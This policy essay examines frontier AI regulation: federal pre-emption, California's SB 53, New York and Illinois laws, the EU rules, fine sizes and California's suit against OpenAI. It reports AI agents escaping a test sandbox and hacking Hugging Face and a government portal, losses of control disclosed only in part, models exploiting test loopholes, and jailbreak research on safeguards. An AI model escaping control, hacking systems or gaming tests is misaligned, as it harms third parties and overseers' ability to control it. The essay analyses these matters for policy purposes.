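The White House's March framework asks Congress to pre-empt, or override, burdensome state laws and set one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones" (quoted in eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*). The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

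Some state rules do conflict. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the association's head, Matt Schruers, gives the example of laws that make online services verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also fears that small companies will leave states where compliance costs too much.

The problem looks much smaller for frontier safety. Schruers's example concerns child protection online, and Koonin names only two state laws in force that put safety duties on frontier developers, California's and New York's. A developer sells much the same model in every state, so it can usually follow the strictest law everywhere, unless one state forbids what another requires. CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra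 tax revenue it expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure is a poor measure of compliance costs.

Conflicting state laws are a reason to pass one good federal law. They support voluntary rules only if Congress overrides the states without replacing their laws. The Senate rejected such a plan 99 to 1 in July 2025, when it struck out a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The White House has kept trying to block state laws by other means. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the state Senate.

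Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, would accept the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety. But he opposes a proposed three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The White House makes the same point about fast-moving technology to argue against regulation, but it applies equally to a freeze. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, now proposes a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. Companies wouldn't get the single rulebook they want, but every state would have some protection.

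### A power that a president could misuse

A government that can block a model can also use that power to reward friends and punish critics. In Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), Sacks expects Democrats to create a federal AI department that makes developers suppress "disinformation" before it approves their models. The article also lists proposals that would grant some power of this kind. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat newly elected to the Senate, wants an agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. Lawmakers in a bipartisan Senate negotiation are discussing a power to block unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft also contains a duty of care for AI companies.

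The Center for American Progress has much the same fear about Trump. It imagines the administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. The two opposing camps can both be right, since each will probably hold the presidency at some point.

There is already evidence of the US government misusing its power over an AI company. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The administration then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously kept for foreign adversaries, and barred military contractors from doing business with it. On 27 August 2026, a California judge called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism (Mondaq,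 *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*).

A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law applied to the company's conduct regardless of its motives. Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would limit the model's military use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic has challenged this decision too.

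The US government has restricted frontier models without a licensing law. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary reviews and ruled out any mandatory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued an export directive against Anthropic's newest models. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation. It couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Cato, which likes the voluntary approach, complains that nobody has defined what the government may do to a company that falls short, and calls this "ripe for abuse".

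The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional vote to overturn them. Anthropic asked for something similar after the June directive. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

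Such a law would be safer than the current ad hoc approach only if Congress wrote it narrowly. A right to sue is not enough, since Anthropic waited about half a year to win in California and then lost under another statute. The law should allow a model to be blocked only for named catastrophic harms, not for its political opinions, and each block should expire within weeks unless a judge extends it. A broad power to block anything "unsafe" would justify much of Sacks's fear.

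### Pledges as a stage on the way to law

Some supporters of voluntary commitments want them to be temporary. The forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote from the Paris AI summit in early 2025 that pledges are normally an early step towards regulation. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, he says that airlines first agreed on safety practices through their own associations, and that these practices later became the basis of federal rules. Companies try something, the parts that work become common practice, and lawmakers can then turn a tested practice into law.

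Common practice can acquire legal force without a statute. Anyone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it took less than reasonable care, and courts often judge this by what similar companies do. Suppose nine of ten developers hire outsiders to check whether their agents can escape a test environment. The tenth does not, and its agents break into a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers can cite the other nine developers' checks as evidence that the tenth was negligent, even if it never signed a pledge.

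This partly answers one of Cato's own worries, that a new developer wouldn't be bound by an agreement it never joined. But Cato concedes that courts would need time to turn the Accord into a legal standard. They would also need a lawsuit first, which usually means somebody has already been hurt. And if every developer does too little, the common practice sets a low standard. Courts can require more than common practice. In 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios, even though most of the industry didn't carry them either. But a company can't easily predict when a court will do this. A cautious lawyer might even advise a developer to promise less, so that fewer of its promises can be used against it in a lawsuit.

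Wildeford acknowledges that companies easily go back on promises. Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and dropped that commitment in 2025. He also doubts that AI leaves enough time for rules to develop in the usual way, as they did over decades in aviation. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse killed 78 people there in 1911, but a large enough AI disaster might leave no chance to learn from it.

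Wildeford argues that lawmakers should step in when companies don't widely follow the best practice or when it isn't good enough. It makes sense to apply this test to one practice at a time. A requirement to publish a safety framework is ready to become law, because some developers already publish one and others promised to but didn't. A requirement to report serious incidents is probably ready too, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed some in 2026 and outsiders can't tell what other developers left out. Numerical limits on dangerous capabilities are not ready, because few companies have defined any that an outsider could measure.

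Outside audits fall in between, and the Accord will provide evidence about them once its first deadlines pass. If the signers have hired auditors by then, and the auditors can see what matters, Congress will have a working practice to copy. A missed deadline, or a strong new developer's refusal to join, would be a good reason for Congress to stop waiting.

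## What do the binding rules now in force require?

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes publishing a safety framework a legal duty. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers under them since 2 August 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will not take effect until 1 January 2027.

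The EU also amended its AI Act in 2026. The amendments mainly postpone separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and leave the duties on frontier models in place.

The three state laws are easy to compare because they share a template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York and Illinois took most of their definitions from California.

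| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | As in California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, or that the EU's AI Office designates |
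| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model and on internal use, protect whistleblowers | Similar, without the whistleblower protections | Similar to California, plus a yearly outside audit | Evaluate models, assess and reduce their risks, secure them, report incidents |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days or 72 hours (accounts differ) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
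| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Enforcer** | State attorney general | State attorney general, with an oversight office in the financial regulator | State attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |

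The Illinois dates and fines come from Latham & Watkins (2026), and Wilson Sonsini (2026) adds that the framework duty starts later than most of the law. CSIS gives 15 days as the usual Illinois deadline for reporting an incident, but *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026) gives 72 hours. The difference will hardly matter to a developer that must also meet New York's 72-hour deadline.

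### Which developers and which dangers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains or begins to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. It reserves the heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. Smaller ones must still report serious incidents and be truthful about catastrophic risk, but the section on fines mentions only large developers. A well-funded startup with no sales could therefore train a frontier model without a safety framework, and SB 53 sets no fine if it fails to report a serious incident.

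Outsiders often can't tell which developers are above the computing threshold. CSIS, using public estimates from Epoch AI, counted three models above it in May 2026 and concluded that the law would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. That is probably too narrow, since developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, and Anthropic has also published a compliance framework for SB 53. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether an outsider could verify that a company is covered.

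The EU's threshold is ten times lower and covered about fifteen more of the models on Epoch AI's list. The AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold that it considers dangerous enough, so the rules can still reach capable models if developers learn to build them with less computing power.

California defines catastrophic risk quite narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in property damage, not counting a fall in share prices. The model would also have to contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

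California is stricter than the EU about models that companies use only internally. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The EU Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a research model used only inside an American laboratory may fall outside it.

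### What changes when a promise becomes law

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. If the framework says the company will test every new model for hacking ability and hold back any that scores above a set limit, the company breaks the law by skipping the test or ignoring the limit. If the promise were voluntary, the company could do either, or delete the promise from its website. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

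SB 53 also bars the company from making materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law doesn't require proof that a statement could have influenced a customer, which the FTC has to show when it alleges deception, so it can also cover misleading claims that matter only to people who never use the product.

Employees whose job is to manage these risks get new whistleblower protections. If one of them shows that reporting a danger contributed to being fired, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and show the reports to directors every quarter. According to CSIS, New York's legislators removed the whistleblower protections from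 their bill. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes that Connecticut has a narrower law focused on whistleblowers and internal reporting.

These rules make it harder for a company to ignore a promise secretly, but it can still weaken one openly. If SB 53 had been in force and xAI's draft framework had been final, releasing Grok 4 above the framework's limits would probably have broken the law. xAI could have avoided this by removing the limits first and giving its reasons within a month. After SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. This appears to have been lawful, since the company published and explained the change.

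SB 53 also sets almost no minimum for what a company must promise in its framework. The law lists ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the protection of model weights, and requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each. A California State Assembly analysis of a July 2025 draft noted that the bill prescribed no specific standards for these plans, and that did not change in the final law.

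This gives a company a legal reason to promise less. A careful company that writes "We will not release a model that scores above 20 percent on this test" takes on a legal risk, because that promise is easy to enforce. It could avoid the risk by writing "We will consider the results and apply suitable safeguards", which is nearly impossible to enforce.

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned wording of this kind. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI, which had rated the model a high risk for hacking, replied that it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.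 Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

The European rules require more, because a company has to satisfy someone besides itself. The AI Act directly requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce their risks. Developers that sign the Code of Practice give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each new model, and the AI Office can object if the measures look too weak. The Code also calls for outside evaluations except, CSIS notes, when a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. Developers that don't sign have to show that they meet the Act in some other way.

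### The break-in that California didn't have to hear about

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about half a year after SB 53 took effect, and the law didn't require OpenAI to tell the state. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that meet the law's definition of "critical". These are:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury
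- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the damage was far less than a billion dollars, which rules out the first three. KQED reports that the law also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. That is less clear from the text, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Still, the state would have had to prove both deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so OpenAI had a good argument that it owed no report.

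Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents, which didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned of all three because companies chose to disclose them.

In most cases, California's SB 53 requires a report only after people have been hurt. This is a serious flaw, because a state that wants early warning of a catastrophe needs to hear about near misses. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in January 2027.

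The EU Code sets a lower bar for reporting. According to CSIS, developers must report serious disruption of vital infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach within five, a death within ten, and harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment within 15. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as a serious breach, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, which OpenAI also offered to the public. Whether it would have counted for the unreleased model involved is less clear.

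### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with rights the public shares. Both laws are older than SB 53, which the title page does not cite.

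Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. He says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already got out. He also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure. No court has ruled on these allegations.

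OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An investigator with a subpoena therefore learned of roughly three times as many incidents as the public did. Many of them may have been minor. OpenAI says that none it has identified was as severe as the one at Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). The state disputes how much that shows and points to an agent that hacked an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

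Bonta got few details even with a subpoena. The complaint says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times. It also told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). That other labs share the problem doesn't excuse OpenAI, but it points to a weakness of enforcing safety by lawsuit. A judge's order would bind only one company, and its rivals could wait to see whether anyone sued them too.

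### Are the fines large enough?

In the earlier payoff table, a company gained $3 billion by cutting corners while its rival was careful. A fine removes that temptation only if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *G* is the gain, *F* is the fine and *p* is the probability that the authorities catch the company and make it pay. If they catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed $6 billion. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed $30 billion.

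The next table compares this with the statutory maximums, again assuming that the authorities catch half of all violations. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent, took in about $400 billion in 2025.

| Rule | Largest fine for one violation | Largest gain it can deter |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million |
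| EU, company with $65 billion in revenue | $1.95 billion | $0.98 billion |
| EU, company with $400 billion in revenue | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| **Needed in the example** | **more than $6 billion** | **$3 billion** |

California's maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned in about eight minutes. For penalties to reach $6 billion, the attorney general would have to prove 6,000 violations, each penalized at the full amount. New York or Illinois would have to prove about 2,000. Catching more violations wouldn't help much, since a developer certain to pay $1 million would still ignore the penalty if $3 billion were at stake.

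The European fine comes much closer because it grows with the company's revenue. It would be enough for Alphabet in this example, but a company needs more than $200 billion in yearly revenue before 3 percent exceeds $6 billion. The Act also uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing developer pays less than it would if the fine were based on current revenue.

The $3 billion figure is invented, and most violations of SB 53 would gain a company far less. Suppose that writing and publishing a proper report on a new model costs $200,000. The maximum fine of $1 million is then enough to deter a company from skipping the report, provided the authorities catch at least one violation in five. Skipping it is easy to catch because anyone can see that the report is missing. The state fines are therefore large enough to make companies publish documents but far too small to make a company give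 up months of lead over a competitor, so they encourage paper compliance.

### What else could make unsafe conduct expensive

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalty would be only $400,000. But courts can count violations differently under the Unfair Competition Law. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California about $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh because the courts counted individual misleading communications. If a court counted each misled ChatGPT customer as a violation, the total could far exceed anything available under SB 53. Judges have a lot of discretion, so OpenAI's lawyers can't easily predict the amount.

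The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. That alone doesn't deter a company that may not be caught. If the authorities catch half of all violations and take back the $3 billion each time, the company still expects to gain $1.5 billion. The authorities would have to add a penalty of more than $3 billion to make the violation unprofitable.

Court orders may matter more than money. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and add other safeguards. He also expects that evidence exchanged before a trial could give a fuller account of what happened, although a settlement could keep much of it private. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless third parties oversee it (Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking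 attacks*).

Delay is expensive for a company in a race. If a developer had Anthropic's $65 billion in yearly revenue and its next model would raise that by a fifth, each month of delay would cost it about $1.1 billion in sales. A six-month order blocking the model would therefore cost more than $6 billion. The European Commission can restrict a model or require its withdrawal from the European market. SB 53 gives California no such power, only fines, which may be one reason Bonta turned to older laws.

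Unlike the fines, these powers are severe enough to influence a company but slow and uncertain. Courts have mostly used nuisance law for problems such as pollution, and they may not accept that it covers AI tests. A judge will also hesitate to halt the work of a company that many businesses depend on. A developer deciding whether to spend another month on safety might reasonably bet that no such order will come.

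Victims can't sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek its fines. A victim such as Hugging Face can still sue for negligence, but a company that has lost little may decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble. Criminal law also fits the case poorly, because the federal computer crime law generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into another company. An expert at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, told KQED that a foreign state that had done the same thing could have faced an indictment.

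Publicity may already have had more effect than any statute. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI keep its records about Hugging Face, and The Next Web reports that the company is rewriting its safety rules. In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53. No fine prompted either step. But publicity depends on somebody disclosing the accident, which SB 53 didn't require.

### What Washington requires

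No federal law sets safety duties specifically for frontier developers. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review, but the few known details suggest that it covers only some of the danger. Officials choose which models to review partly by using tests that may be classified, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the decision. Nolan reports that the review is meant for closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, although a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Models with published weights appear to be exempt, including the Chinese models that most worry policymakers in Washington.

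Companies are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready for release, which would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face incident. Under one reported condition, even the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model while the government examines it.

BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out that the order also contains no safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that meet stated conditions. A company could pass the review and still face a lawsuit from California a month later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI nevertheless have testing agreements with CAISI.

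The export-control directive of 12 June was binding, unlike the review. It took Anthropic's newest models away from every customer for more than two weeks. The lost sales probably cost Anthropic far more than the largest possible fine under SB 53. But the directive didn't set a safety standard that any company could have met in advance, so other developers could learn little from it about how to avoid a similar directive.

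Congress has several proposals before it, but none has become law. The FRONTIER Act would require internal risk management, stronger corporate governance and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Tam describes other bipartisan bills that would add incident reporting, tests before deployment and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. The Great American AI Act is still a draft, and a bill from Senator Mark Warner failed to pass the Senate on 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House Accord. The Accord mentions legislation only as something that may make sense "over time".

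Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. About a month later, a new federal task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It has no power to make rules for developers.

Meanwhile, the administration is trying to weaken the state laws. An executive order from December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. The California Legislature anticipated a federal law and wrote SB 53 so that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. California can also accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. That standard could be voluntary federal guidance, but a developer that chose to follow it and then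 failed to would violate California law. The federal government could spare companies duplicate reports this way without repealing anything, but it would first have to write a standard strict enough to qualify.

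## Which safety measures are worth asking of every company?

Whoever writes a safety standard for frontier developers, in Washington or elsewhere, has to decide what to put in it. A measure is worth asking of every company if it passes five tests:

- It lowers the chance or the size of severe harm.
- Its cost, including any delay, is in proportion to the harm it prevents.
- An outsider can tell whether the company has done it.
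- It still makes sense after the technology changes.
- A company can't easily satisfy it on paper alone.

The cost test is hard to apply with numbers. In an earlier example, a month's delay cost a large developer about $1.1 billion in sales. That delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by more than about 0.01 percentage points, but nobody can measure such a small change. It is more useful for a legislator to ask whether a cheaper measure would do nearly as well.

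Much of the evidence is expert opinion, because hardly anyone has tested what most of these measures achieve. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures and four kinds of risk, from weapons to bias. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 percent agreed that incident reporting would reduce it. The figures were 70 to 86 percent for risk assessment before release, 66 to 75 percent for whistleblower protection and 51 to 84 percent for filtering a model's inputs and outputs.

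The survey isn't enough to decide which measures to require. Only 8 percent of the experts worked in industry, and the experts approved of most of the measures they were shown. The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would supervise it. It therefore leaves out the risk that companies might comply only on paper, which is the main worry about several of the measures.

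The table gives a judgement of six measures on each test.

| Measure | Lowers severe harm | Cost | Outsider can tell | Survives new technology | Hard to fake on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Yes, with measurements | Now low | Yes, by attacking the model | Yes, if the rule sets a result | Yes |
| Testing before release | Only if results can change the decision | Low, unless release has to wait | Partly | The duty does, individual tests don't | No |
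| Protecting model weights | Yes, if the weights stay private | Moderate to extreme | Hardly, without inside access | Mostly | No |
| Incident reporting | Indirectly | Low in money | Not what the company leaves out | Yes | Partly |
| Reports on internal deployment | Indirectly | Fairly low | Hardly, without inside access | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Indirectly | Very low | Partly | Yes | Partly |

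### Safeguards against misuse

Misuse safeguards have the best evidence that they work, because testers can attack a model and count how often they succeed. These safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate programs that screen conversations. Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works on most dangerous requests in a field such as biological weapons.

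The cost of screening has fallen quickly. Anthropic reports that its first screening programs added 23.7 percent to its computing costs and made its model refuse another 0.38 percent of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor from the same company that flags 0.05 percent of real traffic. An intermediate version needed 50 percent more computing than the original. The final version needs about a fortieth as much as the intermediate one, which adds roughly 1 percent to the cost of running the model.

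The evidence that the newer safeguards are also stronger is good but less precise than it looks. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious hole if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers found 13 such holes in the original system in 695,000 attempts, and two in the intermediate version in 226,000. At the original rate they would have found about four in the intermediate version, so the improvement could be luck. They then found five in a cheaper version in 569,000 attempts, compared with about 11 at the original rate. That makes luck a less likely explanation, although the questions and rewards had changed by then.

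Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a way to make it answer all eight questions in full detail. These are a company's results for its own product, and experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks in the cheaper version.

Government testers at AISI saw a similar trend. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Seven hours won't stop a determined expert, but it may stop many amateurs, and it gives the company more time to notice the attempt.

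Davies also found that a model's general ability explains only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resists attack. The rest seems to depend largely on how much engineering work the developer does on safeguards. So a company that doesn't do this work won't get good safeguards just by building a more capable model.

The best reason to ask every company for safeguards against jailbreaks is that an attacker can choose the weakest model that is capable enough. One company's excellent safeguards do little to protect the public if a comparable model is easy to break. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared what an attacker would have to spend to reliably break four leading models and found a gap of more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least an estimated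 $14,000. The attacks did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Models with published weights need a different approach, since anyone can remove a screening program from their own copy. Davies found these models 15 times easier to compromise. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked for biological models with published weights, but that the protection might not last if somebody trained the model further. A rule for these models has to apply before publication, because the developer can't repair a copy afterwards.

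Misuse safeguards also do little to prevent harm from a developer's own agents. OpenAI had switched off some of these safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Testing before release

A test makes a model safer only if the result can change what the company does, as it did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But many results don't clearly support any decision. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

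An outsider can see a published score but not how hard the company tried to bring out the model's abilities. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for doing this, such as letting the model reason step by step. It thought the effect on safety was small, but a company that wanted a low score could leave out the same techniques deliberately, and few readers of its report would notice. Bengio and colleagues found that models now exploit loopholes in tests more often, which makes the problem worse.

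Testing is still worth requiring, because without it companies would know even less about the models they release. But companies should also have to publish how they ran the tests, what the tests couldn't rule out, and what they decided as a result. These requirements should apply before a company gives a model wide access to the company's own systems, as well as before public release.

### Protecting model weights

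The case for protecting model weights rests more on logic than on data. If a company spends heavily on misuse safeguards but little on security, a single theft could undo the benefit, because the stolen copy runs without those safeguards.

Some useful security controls are ordinary good practice. In 2024 Anthropic listed the ones it planned, including approval from more than one person for access to model weights, access that expires, and decoy weights that would reveal an intruder. A rule could require such controls of every developer that keeps its weights private. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and frameworks and found security measures in all but one, a transparency law that Anthropic had proposed.

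Outsiders can judge security only very roughly, because publishing the details would help thieves, but they can see which thieves a company says it is guarding against. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards, it changed its security standard to no longer require protection against any sophisticated insiders. Previously the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. The argument is defensible for weapons, but a reader who knew only that the company "met its security standard" would have missed the change. A security rule needs to name the attackers it covers, and somebody with confidential access has to check the defences.

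### Learning what happens inside the company

Incident reporting got the highest ratings in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, but the experts were rating a wider duty than the one in California's SB 53. The survey's definition included near misses and security threats, while SB 53 mostly requires reports only after somebody has been hurt. The wider duty is more useful because developers who learn that agents escaped a test environment without doing damage can check their own environments before a worse escape happens.

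Reporting costs little money and stays useful as technology changes, since "an agent entered a system it had no permission to enter" will mean much the same in five years. But outsiders can't see what a company leaves out, as with most of OpenAI's losses of control. A precise list of reportable events would help by making an omission a clear violation instead of a matter of opinion.

Reports on internal deployment would cover the risk before anything goes wrong. They should list which models the company uses internally, what those models have access to and how the company monitors them. Monitoring generally means that the company records what its agents do, software flags anything suspicious, and a person who can stop the agent investigates. Companies can check the records afterwards without slowing the work. Requiring approval before an agent acts can prevent more harm, but causes delays.

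There is little direct evidence yet that such reports reduce risk. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund think these reports make the company more transparent, but note that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Before publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that its models could automate AI research was getting harder, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. A required report should therefore include facts, such as how many agents can change the company's safety tests, as well as a judgment on whether the risk is acceptable.

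Whistleblower protection makes the other duties harder to fake, because employees know when a company's documents don't match its work. It puts almost no burden on a company with little to hide. Outsiders can read the contracts and the complaints procedure, though they can't see how managers treat employees who complain.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires the company to give at least 200 employees the complete risk report, so they can object if the public version hides something important. Staff can report violations anonymously, and the company cannot use their contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Other companies could copy these rules at very little cost. But employees can only report what somebody inside has noticed, so whistleblowing can't replace monitoring.

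### What a company will do alone, and what it won't

The measures a company adopts depend on how much it is willing to give up for them. A very cautious developer might accept long delays to minimize the danger. A sensible but rushed developer would skip any measure that delayed it by months. At another company, managers might talk about safety while only a handful of staff take the danger seriously.

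Suppose ten of that company's thousand researchers do. They might get about 1 percent of its computing power, and their colleagues would soon drop any measure that made their own work harder. The ten could perhaps check the records of what agents did last week, but they couldn't make every engineer wait for permission before starting an agent.

Even this may be too hopeful. In a large company, nearly every useful change affects somebody else's system, and other teams would have to hand over their records. Managers could also stop sharing information with the ten, or avoid hiring people like them.

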